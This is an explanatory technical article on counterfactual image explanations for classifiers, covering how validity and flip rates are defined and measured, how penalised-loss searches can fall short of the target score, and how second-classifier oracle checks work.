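# Counterfactual images that miss the target prediction, and how their validity is checked

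## What a counterfactual image is and what it means to reach the target

A counterfactual image is an edited picture meant to change the prediction of a given model, called the explained model, while staying close to the original and looking real. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable, use these images to find out which visible features a model responds to. The explained model is usually a classifier, which assigns a class such as "smiling", but sometimes it is a regressor, which outputs a number such as an age.

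In an invented example, a classifier that detects smiles gives a photograph of a man with closed lips a probability of 0.04 for "smiling" and so labels it "not smiling". A generator then lifts the corners of the mouth, leaving the hair and background alone, and the classifier gives the new picture 0.91. A developer who compares the two pictures learns that a change at the mouth is enough to reverse this decision. If the edit had ended at 0.38, a person might still see a faint smile, but the label would still be "not smiling", and the developer would have learned only that an edit of this size is too small. The task is a standard one. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs it on photographs of celebrities and stops editing once the probability of the target class reaches 0.85.

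It is hard to tell by eye whether an edited image has changed a classifier's prediction. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), closing the open mouth in a photograph barely lowered a smile classifier's confidence, although heatmap methods had marked the mouth as important. Brightening another picture, including the skin tone, changed a very uncertain prediction to "smile". In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) noticed from their edited faces that high cheekbones pushed a classifier towards "smiling", then confirmed this on a person who was not smiling. A finding like that depends on the edited images having changed the prediction.

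### The ideal problem and its softer substitutes

In its ideal form, the task is to find the closest realistic image for which the explained model gives the target prediction. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write down the two-class case. Slightly generalised, it reads:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ∈ T and x′ ∈ M

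Here x is the original image, x′ the edited image, d a distance and f the model being explained. T is the set of outputs that count as the target prediction, and M is the set of realistic images, called the data manifold. Reaching the target prediction is a hard condition, so an image that falls even slightly short of it is not a solution, however realistic and close to the original it is.

Nobody can solve the problem in this form, because there is no formula for the set of realistic images, only generators that approximate it from examples. A search through a neural network's outputs also easily stalls on a plateau or in a local minimum. Practical methods therefore replace the condition with a softer objective. Some minimise a weighted loss that trades off a term for the target prediction against a distance penalty. Some steer the sampler of a generative model towards the target class,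 and others train a network to make the edit. All of these methods push towards T, but none guarantees reaching it.

In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, Duell and Fan (2026) treat reaching the target as both a hard requirement and a soft penalty. They define a safe counterfactual as one whose target probability p exceeds 1 − δ, for some small δ. Their generator, however, minimises a weighted sum of five terms, one of which is the shortfall max(1 − δ − p, 0). The sum can reach its minimum with the shortfall still above zero, if closing it would add more to the sum through greater distance or lower realism than it removed. Their theorems about what happens when the model later changes therefore assume that the counterfactual already meets the definition.

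As a compromise, FiRe updates the image at most 15 times. It checks the score after each update and stops as soon as the score reaches 0.85. If the score never reaches 0.85, FiRe returns the last image anyway. On the smile task, Zeng and colleagues reached the target class for 92.4% of images with a limit of 5 updates, 99.1% with 10 and 99.9% with 15. Raising the limit to 20 gave no further improvement.

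Other methods don't run a search for each image. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, shift an image's internal representation along one direction, as far as the data support, and decode the result into a picture. This is very fast, but the size of the shift depends on the data and not on the explained model's score. To see which directions matter to a classifier, they run it on the decoded pictures and count the edits that flipped its decision. Any method that gave up the hard condition needs some check of this kind after the image is finished.

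### How strict is "valid"?

A counterfactual image is valid if the explained model gives the target prediction for the finished image. In practice, "validity" covers requirements of three strengths. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) records the first two. A formal definition requires only that the prediction differ from the original one, while a stricter reading requires the model to assign the image to the desired class. The third requirement adds a minimum score, which Duell and Fan set at 1 − δ. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) similarly requires the desired class "with high predicted probability".

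With two classes, any change in the predicted class reaches the target, since a face no longer classified as "not smiling" must be classified as "smiling". With a third class, the prediction can change to something other than the target. Suppose a classifier sorts faces into "serious", "smiling" and "surprised". The original image is classified as "serious", the target is "smiling" and the threshold is 0.85. The scores below are again invented.

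| Image | Serious | Smiling | Surprised | Prediction changed? | Target class on top? | Target at 0.85 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | | |
| Lips parted | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | yes | no | no |
| Lips parted, corners raised | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | yes | yes | no |
| Broad smile | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 | yes | yes | yes |

For the face with parted lips, the edit more than doubled the score for "smiling" and changed the label from "serious" to "surprised". This is a success under the loosest definition, but the picture would mislead a developer who took it as an answer to "what would make this face count as smiling?"

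Researchers choose their own thresholds. Zeng and colleagues stop at 0.85, Augustin and colleagues looked for 0.9 when tuning the rival methods in their comparison, and Duell and Fan use 0.95 in a worked example. An image that scores 0.87 would meet only the first threshold.

Real scores often fall in this middle range. Augustin and colleagues used an older editing method to turn a photograph of a keeshond dog into a chow. At three settings, each keeping the picture closer to the original than the last, the explained model scored "chow" at 0.77, 0.55 and 0.07. At 0.55, "chow" is the top class, because no other class can score above 0.45, but the picture fails every threshold just mentioned. When they turned a lynx into a cheetah, one setting produced a score of 0.38. Their classifier has a thousand classes, so we can't tell from that score alone whether "cheetah" was the top class.

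For a regressor there is no winning class, and the natural measure is how far the output lies from the target number.

### The flip rate and what has to come with it

The flip rate is the share of attempted counterfactuals that are valid. Bender and colleagues (2025) write it as N_flipped / N_total, where N_total is the number of images for which they attempted a counterfactual. Other papers use the terms flip ratio, target accuracy or conditional validity.

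The number of attempts matters partly because it affects how precisely the success rate is known. With 95 successes in 100 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98%; with 9,500 in 10,000, it is less than a percentage point wide. Readers also need the number to work out how many images were left out of other measurements, since researchers usually compute realism on valid counterfactuals only. The definition of an attempt matters too. For its task on private images, *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) includes only images that the classifier got right beforehand, and counts an image as a success if at least one of its counterfactuals flips the prediction. This is a reasonable measure, but it will be higher than the share of individual counterfactuals that work, unless each image's counterfactuals all succeed or all fail.

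Retries have the same effect. If a single try succeeds half the time, at least one of three independent tries succeeds 87.5% of the time. Actual retries are not independent, because a hard image tends to stay hard, so the gain is probably smaller. The method in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) starts over with new settings whenever it fails to find a valid counterfactual. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tries weights of 8, 10 and 15 in turn for the classification term. Retrying is sensible for a developer who needs one working example, but it becomes a problem when a table compares the resulting success rate with that of a method that had one try.

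Tuning can matter even more. Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME, an earlier diffusion-based method, on a set of high-resolution faces and got a flip rate of 41% with its default settings and 97% after increasing the scale of its loss. Both figures are correct, but each describes DiME only at the settings used.

The flip rate has to be measured on the final image, because a clean-up step can undo a successful edit. Jeanneret and colleagues' method, ACE, first searches for an edit and then cleans up the result. On the smile task, the flip rate after the search was 99.82%. When they cleaned up the images with a diffusion model using all of its denoising steps, the rate fell to 93.37%. Their final version, which uses fewer steps and restores the original image outside the edited region, reached 99.86%.

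A report should also name the model that produced the score. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses an external classifier to compute its "flip rate". Such a classifier, called an oracle, can detect whether the edited image shows the target attribute, but not whether the explained model changed its prediction.

### Closeness, realism and adversarial examples

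Closeness is the distance between an original and its counterfactual. Researchers measure it on the pixels directly, or with LPIPS, which compares the two images in the feature space of a neural network and tracks human judgements of similarity better. Realism is harder to measure on a single picture, so the usual metric, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, compares two whole sets. A fixed recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and each set is then summarised by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features:

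FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Lower distance and FID are better, but a program that returned every picture unchanged would score zero on both against the originals, and its flip rate would also be zero. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, points out that the best value of these metrics lies between no edit and a ruined image. Jeanneret and colleagues add that even in successful edits, the untouched pixels dominate the FID. They therefore split the dataset, edit one part and compare it with the other, so that no counterfactual is compared with its own original.

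The opposite failure is an adversarial example, an image altered so that a model's prediction flips without any change in content that a person would notice. Augustin and colleagues show an edited picture of a ladybug that an ordinary classifier gives 0.99 for "weevil", although the picture has hardly changed visibly. It would pass all three tests of validity and score very well on closeness, even though it explains nothing. Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that restricting the search to realistic images does not rule out such cases, because a classifier's output also has spurious local variations among realistic images. FID does not reliably catch them either, so *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports a second FID, computed with a robust network.

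A robust classifier is trained to resist adversarial examples. Its gradients, which indicate how to alter each pixel to raise a class's score, tend to follow visible features, so using them to edit an image produces recognisable changes such as fur or stripes. However, robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Swapping in a robust classifier also doesn't help explain one already in use, because the explanation would be about a different model.

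Most recent generators are diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. In training, the model sees pictures mixed with random noise,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x₀ is the clean picture, ε the noise and ᾱ_t a number that shrinks as the step t grows, and it learns to predict the noise. To edit a photograph, a method typically adds a moderate amount of noise to it and then denoises it while the explained model's gradient nudges each step towards the target, a technique called classifier guidance. The explained model, though, learned from clean photographs, and the intermediate images are noisy. Many methods get around this by estimating the clean picture at each step and taking the gradient there. Zeng and colleagues point out that a quick estimate can be inaccurate and the gradients from it unstable. The scores that steer the sampler are in any case scores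 of these estimates, and the finished image can score differently.

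## Searching with a penalised loss

The simplest substitute for the hard condition is the weighted loss:

L(x′) = ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here t is the target prediction, and the prediction loss ℓ shrinks as the output f(x′) of the model being explained approaches t. The second term is the distance penalty. For a classifier, ℓ is usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability of the target class. It is 6.9 at p = 0.001, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 1. The search starts at the original image and repeatedly uses the gradient to change the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss. Some methods instead change a latent code, which is a short list of numbers that a decoder network turns into an image.

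### When the exact minimum falls short

An "image" made of a single number x is enough to show the problem. Let the target score be σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which passes 0.5 at x = 0. In a real network, x would be the logit, the raw output that the last step squashes into a probability. The original is x = −2, with a score of 0.12. With a squared distance, the loss is

L(x) = −log σ(x) + λ(x + 2)²

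Moving right lowers the first term at a rate of 1 − σ(x) and raises the second at a rate of 2λ(x + 2). The minimum is where the two rates are equal:

1 − σ(x) = 2λ(x + 2)

At x = 0 the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 4λ, so the score at the minimum exceeds 0.5 only if λ is below 0.125. With λ = 0.25 the search ends at x = −0.67, where the score is 0.34. A better optimiser would end in the same place, because this is the exact minimum of the loss.

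Stricter thresholds need much smaller weights. The minimum reaches a score of 0.85 only if λ is about 0.020 or less. For 0.95 the limit is about 0.005, and for 0.99 it is below 0.001.

An absolute-value penalty, λ|x + 2|, instead has a gradient of the same size, λ, at every distance from the original. The search therefore stops where 1 − σ(x) = λ, and the final score is 1 − λ. This holds for λ below 0.88, the size of the prediction loss's gradient at the starting point. With a larger λ, the search never leaves the original.

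| λ | Final score, squared penalty | Final score, absolute-value penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The final score also depends on where the search starts. Under the squared penalty with λ = 0.05, a search from a logit of −2 ends at a score of 0.71, one from −4 at 0.57 and one from −6 at 0.43. A developer who uses one λ for a whole dataset will therefore tend to flip the prediction on images where the model was unsure and fail on those where it was confident. The absolute-value penalty gives 0.95 from all three starts, but only because the logit in this example rises by one per unit of distance. If it rose by s per unit, the final score would be 1 − λ/s. In a real network, s differs from image to image and changes during the search, so choosing λ doesn't guarantee a particular score.

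### Stalled searches and unreachable targets

A search may end below the target for three reasons: the penalty is heavy, the search stalls before it reaches the minimum, or no allowed image has the target score. In each case the developer sees an image that scores perhaps 0.3, but the remedies differ.

Whether a search stalls depends partly on the prediction loss. Suppose the model assigns the target class a probability p of 0.001. The squared error on the probability, (1 − p)², has a slope of 2p(1 − p)² with respect to the logit, or about 0.002. The slope of the cross-entropy is 1 − p, or about 1, which is 500 times as steep. The squared error has such a small slope because the probability barely changes with the logit when the model is very sure. The logarithm in the cross-entropy cancels this effect.

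Even a light penalty can outweigh a slope of 0.002. Suppose the search again starts from a score of 0.001 and uses the squared error plus an absolute-value penalty with λ = 0.01. The penalty's slope is five times as steep as the prediction loss's and opposes it, so the search never moves. Yet the true minimum of this loss is at a score of 0.93, where the loss is 0.10 instead of 1.00. With the same penalty, cross-entropy would have taken the search to a score of 0.99.

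Cross-entropy is now the common choice. For example, *Counterfactual Training* (2026) applies it to the logits in all its generators, along with an absolute-value distance penalty. The search can still stall, because the logit can be flat or bumpy as a function of the pixels. Such plateaus also occur in methods that steer a diffusion model.

A target is unreachable when no allowed image has the target score. Pixel values have limits, a decoder can produce only certain images, and some methods cap the distance from the original. If x in the toy example may not exceed 1, the highest possible score is 0.73, so no choice of λ will produce 0.85.

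To find out which problem they have, developers can lower λ and run the search again. If the score rises, the penalty was too heavy. If it doesn't, they can set λ to zero and search from several starting points. If one of these runs reaches the target, the earlier search had stalled. If they all end at the same low score, the target is probably unreachable, though failed searches can't prove that.

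### Wachter's rule: raise the weight until the score is close enough

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to avoid fixing the weight in advance. They put the weight on the prediction term, and their problem reads

min over x′, max over c of: c · (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

They call this weight λ. This report calls it c because raising it has the same effect as lowering λ in the loss above (c = 1/λ). Maximising over c restores the hard condition. If x′ misses the target, increasing c without limit makes the whole expression infinite, so only images that hit the target exactly have a finite value.

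Wachter and colleagues solve the problem for one value of c, check the score, then raise c and solve again "until a sufficiently close solution is found". In the toy example with the squared penalty, starting at c = 4 and doubling c each time gives final scores of 0.34, 0.50, 0.66, 0.79 and 0.88. A developer who wants 0.85 would stop after the fifth run. By then x has moved 3.96 units, although 3.73 would have been enough. A few more runs with c between 32 and 64 would remove most of the excess.

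The rule deals directly with a penalty that is too heavy, and it also helps with some stalls. In the earlier case where the squared error had a slope of only 0.002, the search starts to move once c exceeds about 500. Wachter and colleagues deal with local minima by starting each run from different random values and keeping the best result.

If the target is unreachable, however, the score never gets close enough, so the rule keeps raising c until the distance hardly counts. The search then returns the highest-scoring image it can find, no matter how far it is from the original. An implementation therefore needs a limit. The open-source library Alibi accepts any score within a set tolerance of the target probability and adjusts the weight during the search. Its default settings, as listed by its developer Seldon, are a target probability of 1.0, a tolerance of 0.05, and at most 10 adjustments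 of the weight, with up to 1,000 gradient steps for each. By default, Alibi accepts any class other than the original, which is the loosest of the usual definitions of validity.

Wachter and colleagues did not test the rule on photographs. One of their examples was a small network that predicts law students' grades from three variables, and they warned that counterfactuals for natural images needed more research first because of adversarial examples. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) shows this problem with three search methods that each turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. All three results are valid, with a very high probability of being a 7, but the one made with Wachter's method is almost indistinguishable from the original 9 because nothing in the rule keeps the image realistic.

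### Which image to return

A search produces a long series of images, and the method has to pick one. Many methods stop at the first image whose score passes a threshold. This saves time and avoids unnecessary changes, but the image may be only just past the boundary. In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that a digit the classifier only just labels a "6" may lack the key features of a real 6. The search may also never reach the threshold if the score at the minimum of the loss is below it.

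Another option is to let the search continue, record every valid image and return the closest one. Suppose λ is 0.25 in the toy example and the search uses a large step size of 2.5. The search first moves from −2 to 0.20, where the score is 0.55, then oscillates and settles at the minimum, where the score is 0.34. A method that returns the last step fails here, but one that keeps the closest valid step returns a counterfactual. Keeping the record takes almost no extra computation, since the search usually computes the scores anyway.

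Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, drop λ altogether, on the grounds that it "has no direct interpretation". They fix a maximum distance ε from the original and look for the image with the highest target probability inside it:

maximise log p(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

In the toy example, budgets of 1, 2 and 3 give scores of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. A miss is now easier to interpret, because if the optimiser found the highest-scoring image within the budget, no image within that distance reaches the target. Boreiko and colleagues run the search from five random starting points, with 75 steps each, to guard against stalls.

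In their user study, 18 machine-learning researchers judged edited versions of 94 images, made with three measures of distance. One of the worst-rated images was a paddle that the methods had tried to turn into a bearskin, the tall fur cap. Boreiko and colleagues explain that the necessary changes exceeded the limit on how far an image could be altered, so none of the three versions was meaningful.

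A search with a fixed budget usually doesn't find the closest counterfactual. It makes the largest change allowed, as long as that raises the score, even when a small change would flip the prediction. Boreiko and colleagues found that small budgets were enough for some images while others needed much larger ones, and they recommend letting users vary the budget.

### Evidence from digits, faces and X-rays

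Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, first tried the plain penalised loss on handwritten digits, with cross-entropy and an absolute-value penalty on the pixels. They had to set λ to 0.001 because the search did not converge to the target class with higher values. Even this small weight matters, because the distance adds up the changes in all the pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a hundred pixels from black to white adds 0.1 to the loss. They stopped each search at a target probability of 0.99 or after 500 steps. Many of their dozens of attempts did not produce a convincing digit.

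They also ran an earlier method by Schut and colleagues, which changes only a few pixels at a time and has no distance penalty in its loss. When they used it to turn a 5 into a 1, the target probability was still around 0.00001 after 500 steps. A distance penalty can't have caused this failure. The target was probably reachable too, since a third method, REVISE, produced an image with a probability above 0.99 for "1", although it looked like an arbitrary symbol. The search therefore probably stalled or was far too slow.

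Theobald and colleagues attribute the stalls to the shape of the classifier's output. They trained 50 classifiers, moved gradually from one digit to another in the latent space of an image generator, and plotted the target probability along the way. For ordinary classifiers, it stayed near 0, jumped, and then stayed near 1. They call this the "plateau effect" and attribute it to training, which rewards steep transitions between classes. Some curves also had several local maxima. In one search from a 3 to an 8, REVISE with a group of classifiers spent more than 200 steps trying to escape one and ended with an unrealistic image.

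The paper's method, also called Clarity, trains a group of classifiers directly on the latent codes, where the transitions are smoother, and averages their losses. The digits look better, but test accuracy drops from about 99% to 96%. Like a substitute robust classifier, it can't explain a model that is already in use, and like FiRe, it returns the last image if the search runs out of steps. Even when the search reaches the threshold, the score is for the latent code, not the finished image.

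Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, show on faces how abruptly a weight can become too heavy. Their method treats the explained model as a black box and needs only its outputs. It makes many small variations of a single source image, trains a small network to predict the loss for each, and uses that network to find a promising direction in the latent space of a diffusion model. To edit a new image, it takes 128 evenly spaced steps in this direction and keeps the picture with the lowest value of

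f(x′) + λ · LPIPS(x, x′)

where f is now the score of the original class, which should fall. When Sobieski and Biecek varied λ, the decision flipped at 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but not at 2 or 4. They chose λ = 1 for all further experiments, partly because it was the largest value that still worked.

That choice leaves little margin for harder images, because the sweep appears to use only the source image. With λ = 1, the flip rate was 97.5% for smiles and 96.0% for age on high-resolution celebrity faces. On chest X-rays, it ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity. The method keeps the picture with the lowest loss even if it is invalid, so it may have passed over a valid picture among the 128 in some of the misses. Choosing the closest valid picture instead would take no extra computation.

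For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the main direction flipped the prediction for 78.3% of the X-rays, while another direction in the same latent space flipped it for 99.2%. The generator could therefore produce valid images for nearly all of them, so an unreachable target can't explain most of the misses. Either the method searched along the wrong direction or the penalty made it stop too early.

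Other sweeps gave similar results. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports that, on three tabular datasets, a heavier distance term typically lowers the flip rate, while a heavier validity term raises it but makes the changes larger. Augustin and colleagues saw the same pattern with the older editing method that had struggled with the keeshond, which steers a sampler but uses the same two kinds of weight. They used it to turn a weasel into a guinea pig. With the classifier weight at 10, raising the distance weight from 100 to 500 and then 1,000 lowered the target score from 0.86 to 0.12 and then 0.05. With the classifier weight at 25, the scores were 0.93, 0.97 and 0.70. They concluded that no single setting of that method works across images and classifiers.

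Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, use a prediction loss that switches itself off. Their method, PLACE, searches in a latent space and minimises a weighted sum of four terms: the prediction loss, the distance between latent codes, the LPIPS distance between pictures, and a term for how typical the new code is of the target class. The prediction loss is

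max(0.55 − p, 0)

Once the target probability p reaches 0.55, this term is zero and only the other three terms still affect the image. With a loss of this kind, unlike with cross-entropy, the search can reach the threshold exactly at a finite weight. In the toy example with an absolute-value distance of weight 1, the search ends at exactly p = 0.55 when the prediction weight is 10.

However, the loss has a shallow slope when the model gives the original class a very high probability. At a target probability of 0.001, its slope with respect to the logit is only 0.001, half that of the squared error. This may be one reason why Lenkiewicz and colleagues needed to weight the prediction loss 1,000 times as heavily as the latent distance on celebrity faces, compared with 10 times on handwritten digits.

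PLACE reached 100% validity on both datasets, as did Clarity and REVISE, which Lenkiewicz and colleagues ran for comparison. On faces, however, the REVISE images had an LPIPS distance of 0.952 from the originals, compared with 0.21 for PLACE. Their FID was 442.67, compared with 124.27 for PLACE and 105.01 for Clarity, the best of the three. The 100% is also hard to interpret, because the paper does not report the number of attempts and PLACE aims only slightly above 0.5, so many of its counterfactuals would probably fail a threshold of 0.85.

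### The case for a fixed weight

Many methods use a fixed λ, even though it is bound to miss the target for some images. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, gives three reasons for using a soft constraint. The optimisation problem with a hard constraint is often difficult to solve. It may also have no solution when the model is nonlinear or its predictions are noisy, whereas a soft constraint always returns a result. Finally, the weight has a natural meaning as the trade-off between reaching the goal and keeping the change feasible.

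Kinjo also gives the fixed weight a basis in probability. Suppose that, before looking at the model, we give each counterfactual a probability proportional to exp(−d), where d is its distance from the original. We then update this belief by multiplying it by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the prediction loss and η is its weight. The most probable counterfactual maximises exp(−ηℓ − d), and so minimises the penalised loss ηℓ + d. On this view, minimising the penalised loss is a complete problem in its own right, and an answer that falls short of the target is a compromise between two sources of evidence, the distance and the prediction loss.

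In one of Kinjo's experiments, which used simulated data and a numerical target, the average squared error of the most probable counterfactual fell from 8.24 with η = 0 to 0.045 with η = 1. A fixed weight can therefore bring the prediction very close to the target if the weight suits the data. But none of the experiments involve images, and the effect of a weight of 1 depends on the units of distance.

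A second experiment, with ten variables, shows that a reasonable weight doesn't guarantee a small error. Kinjo tried two ways of minimising the same objective. When testing how stable the answers were, Kinjo counted a squared error of up to 0.35 as a success. Picking the most probable point from a finite random sample gave an error of 1.82, while a direct search from 20 starting points gave 0.017. Both used the same weight, so the large error came from the search method.

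The reason about missing solutions seems the strongest of the three. When a target is out of reach, a fixed weight returns an image near the original, while Wachter's rule without a limit may return one that has little to do with it. The first reason is weaker, because Wachter's rule only requires solving a series of soft problems, each no harder than the one with a fixed weight. Kinjo disagrees with Boreiko and colleagues about the meaning of the weight, and both have a point. The weight does set an exchange rate between distance and prediction loss, but a user can't tell from it whether the image will score 0.85.

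## Checking the result with a second classifier

A search can reach a high target score and still return an image without the target feature, as Wachter's method did with the handwritten 9. To catch such cases, researchers check the image with an oracle, a second classifier that was not used to make it. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, proposed two checks of this kind after finding that common metrics can give good scores to tiny, adversarial-like changes.

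### Metrics that reward tiny changes

Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three generators. The first two, Wachter's gradient search and a prototype search by Van Looveren and Klaise, ran in Alibi with default settings and explained an ordinary convolutional network. The prototype search also pulls the image towards a typical example of the target class. The third generator, ECINN, uses an invertible network that classifies images and can run backwards to produce them, and it explains that same network. The comparison therefore mixes differences between generators with differences between explained models. Hvilshøj and colleagues accept this because they were testing the metrics, not looking for the best generator.

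The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), celebrity faces with and without makeup (CelebA-HQ), and an artificial dataset called FakeMNIST. FakeMNIST images also show digits, but their labels depend only on which of ten pixels in the top-left corner is lit.

Besides the flip rate, pixel distance and FID, they tested two scores based on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. IM1 divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by the error of one trained on the original class. IM2 measures how much the target-class reconstruction differs from that of an autoencoder trained on all classes. Lower is better for both. The results for faces were:

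| Generator | Flip rate | Pixel distance | IM1 | 100 × IM2 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 96.1% | 147 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 82.8% |
| Prototype search | 81.1% | 344 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 32.8% |
| ECINN | 99.3% | 684 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 89.9% |

Hvilshøj and colleagues judged ECINN's faces the most realistic, but the gradient search did best on distance, IM1 and IM2. ECINN had the best FID on faces but not on MNIST, where the gradient search scored 50 and ECINN 91 (lower is better). The mismatch between scores and appearance is clearer in some single images. An almost black picture had a better IM2 than a legible 8. Of two edits meant to turn a 7 into a 9, the one that still looked like a 7 had about a tenth of the pixel distance of the one that looked like a 9.

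### The label variation score and the oracle score

The label variation score is for datasets that have several labels per image, such as "makeup", "lipstick" and "smiling" for faces. Hvilshøj and colleagues train a separate classifier o_l for each label l and measure how much its output changes between the original x and the edited image x′:

LVS_l = (1/N) Σ JS(o_l(x), o_l(x′))

The sum runs over N images. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and at most 1 when measured in bits. If an edit raises the probability of "makeup" from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.53, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives 0.01. A good edit should have a high score for the target label and low scores for unrelated ones.

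On FakeMNIST, ECINN changed the output of the corner-pixel classifier but not that of the digit classifier, while both searches also disturbed the digits. On faces, ECINN had a large effect on makeup, lipstick and attractiveness, and a small one on smiling and high cheekbones. The score can't detect changes in features that nobody has labelled. It also doesn't depend on the direction of a change, so a fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.1 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

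The oracle score needs only one label per image. Hvilshøj and colleagues train one more classifier o, with the same architecture as the explained network but a new random start, and count how often it gives the same class as the explained model f:

oracle score = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′) = o(x′)]

The bracket is 1 if the classes match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning is that an adversarial change exploits chance features of one network's weights, which a network trained from different initial weights won't share. Adding lipstick, by contrast, should affect any competent makeup classifier. *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) applies the score to handwritten digits and treats frequent disagreement between the classifiers as a sign that the edits are adversarial.

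ECINN had the highest oracle score on all three datasets, as Hvilshøj and colleagues expected. The gradient search's score on faces is harder to reconcile with their reasoning. They describe its changes as tiny and adversarial-like, yet the oracle gave the same class as the explained model for 82.8% of the search's valid face images. Many of these changes may also have caused the oracle, which had the same architecture, to misclassify the images. The oracle may also have assigned some of the originals to the target class before any change, which the score would not reveal because it uses only the finished image. Counting only originals that both models assign to the source class would rule out this second possibility.

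### Which agreements should count

Suppose a generator edits 100 faces that both models classify as "not smiling", with "smiling" as the target. In this invented example, the two models classify the edited images as follows:

| | Oracle: smiling | Oracle: not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explained model: smiling** | 38 | 52 | 90 |
| **Explained model: not smiling** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

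The flip rate is 90%. The oracle score over all 100 images is 46%, because the formula counts the 38 images that both models classify as "smiling" and also the 8 failures that both still classify as "not smiling". Returning every face unchanged would give an oracle score of 100%.

For this reason Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, call the oracle score "not fit for purpose". They recommend the oracle target accuracy instead, which is the share of all edited images that the oracle assigns to the target class t:

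oracle target accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[o(x′) = t]

Here it is 40%. They also use several oracles instead of one, because any single classifier makes mistakes.

The objection applies less to Hvilshøj and colleagues' experiments than to their formula, because they computed the score on valid images only. In this example, that gives 38 out of 90, or 42%. With two classes, this restriction removes every image on which the models agree on the wrong class. With ten digits, some of these images can remain, because they count any change of class as valid. If an edit was meant to turn a 4 into a 7 and both models classify the result as a 9, it still raises the oracle score. In their text, they describe the score as the share of images that both models assign to the target class, and a formula that followed this description would have avoided the problem.

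Oracle target accuracy is flawed too, because it includes the 2 images that didn't flip the explained model and so aren't counterfactuals. The joint success rate, which counts only images that both models assign to the target class, is 38%. Readers can't work it out from the other two figures, because with a flip rate of 90% and an oracle target accuracy of 40%, the joint rate could be anything from 30% to 40%. If both figures were 50%, it could be anything from 0% to 50%. Publishing all four counts would give readers the joint rate. Bender, Kunz and colleagues report joint success both as a share of all images and as a share of the flips, although their second model is a distilled copy, trained to imitate the explained model.

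### The oracle's own mistakes

Part of any disagreement comes from the oracle. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of oracle matters. Their generator, RadCF, adds or removes an effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lung). No model is being explained in this test, so the score depends entirely on the oracle. They ran six public classifiers on the same edited images, each with a decision threshold tuned on real X-rays. RadCF's success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across the six.

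The lowest figure came from the weakest classifier, which correctly classified only 68% of real X-rays with an effusion and 70% of those without. Even flawless edits would therefore probably score only about 70% with this oracle. Oracle target accuracy is much easier to interpret alongside the oracle's accuracy on real images of the target class.

Xing and colleagues compared seven methods and found almost the same ranking under all six oracles, but the gaps between methods were less stable. RadCF beat one version of an autoencoder-based method by 1.6 percentage points with one oracle and by 21.1 with another. Hvilshøj and colleagues found something similar on MNIST when they rescaled the pixel values and retrained the evaluation models. The three generators kept the same order, but the oracle score of the gradient search fell from 73% to 48% for the same edited digits. Oracle scores are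 thus fairly good for ranking methods within one study but poor for comparing numbers across studies.

The second classifier can also make the opposite mistake of agreeing when it shouldn't, which is harder to detect. Bender, Kunz and colleagues point out that checks with a second classifier are "structurally blind" to a pattern that fools every model trained on the same data. Adding more such models to a committee therefore doesn't help.

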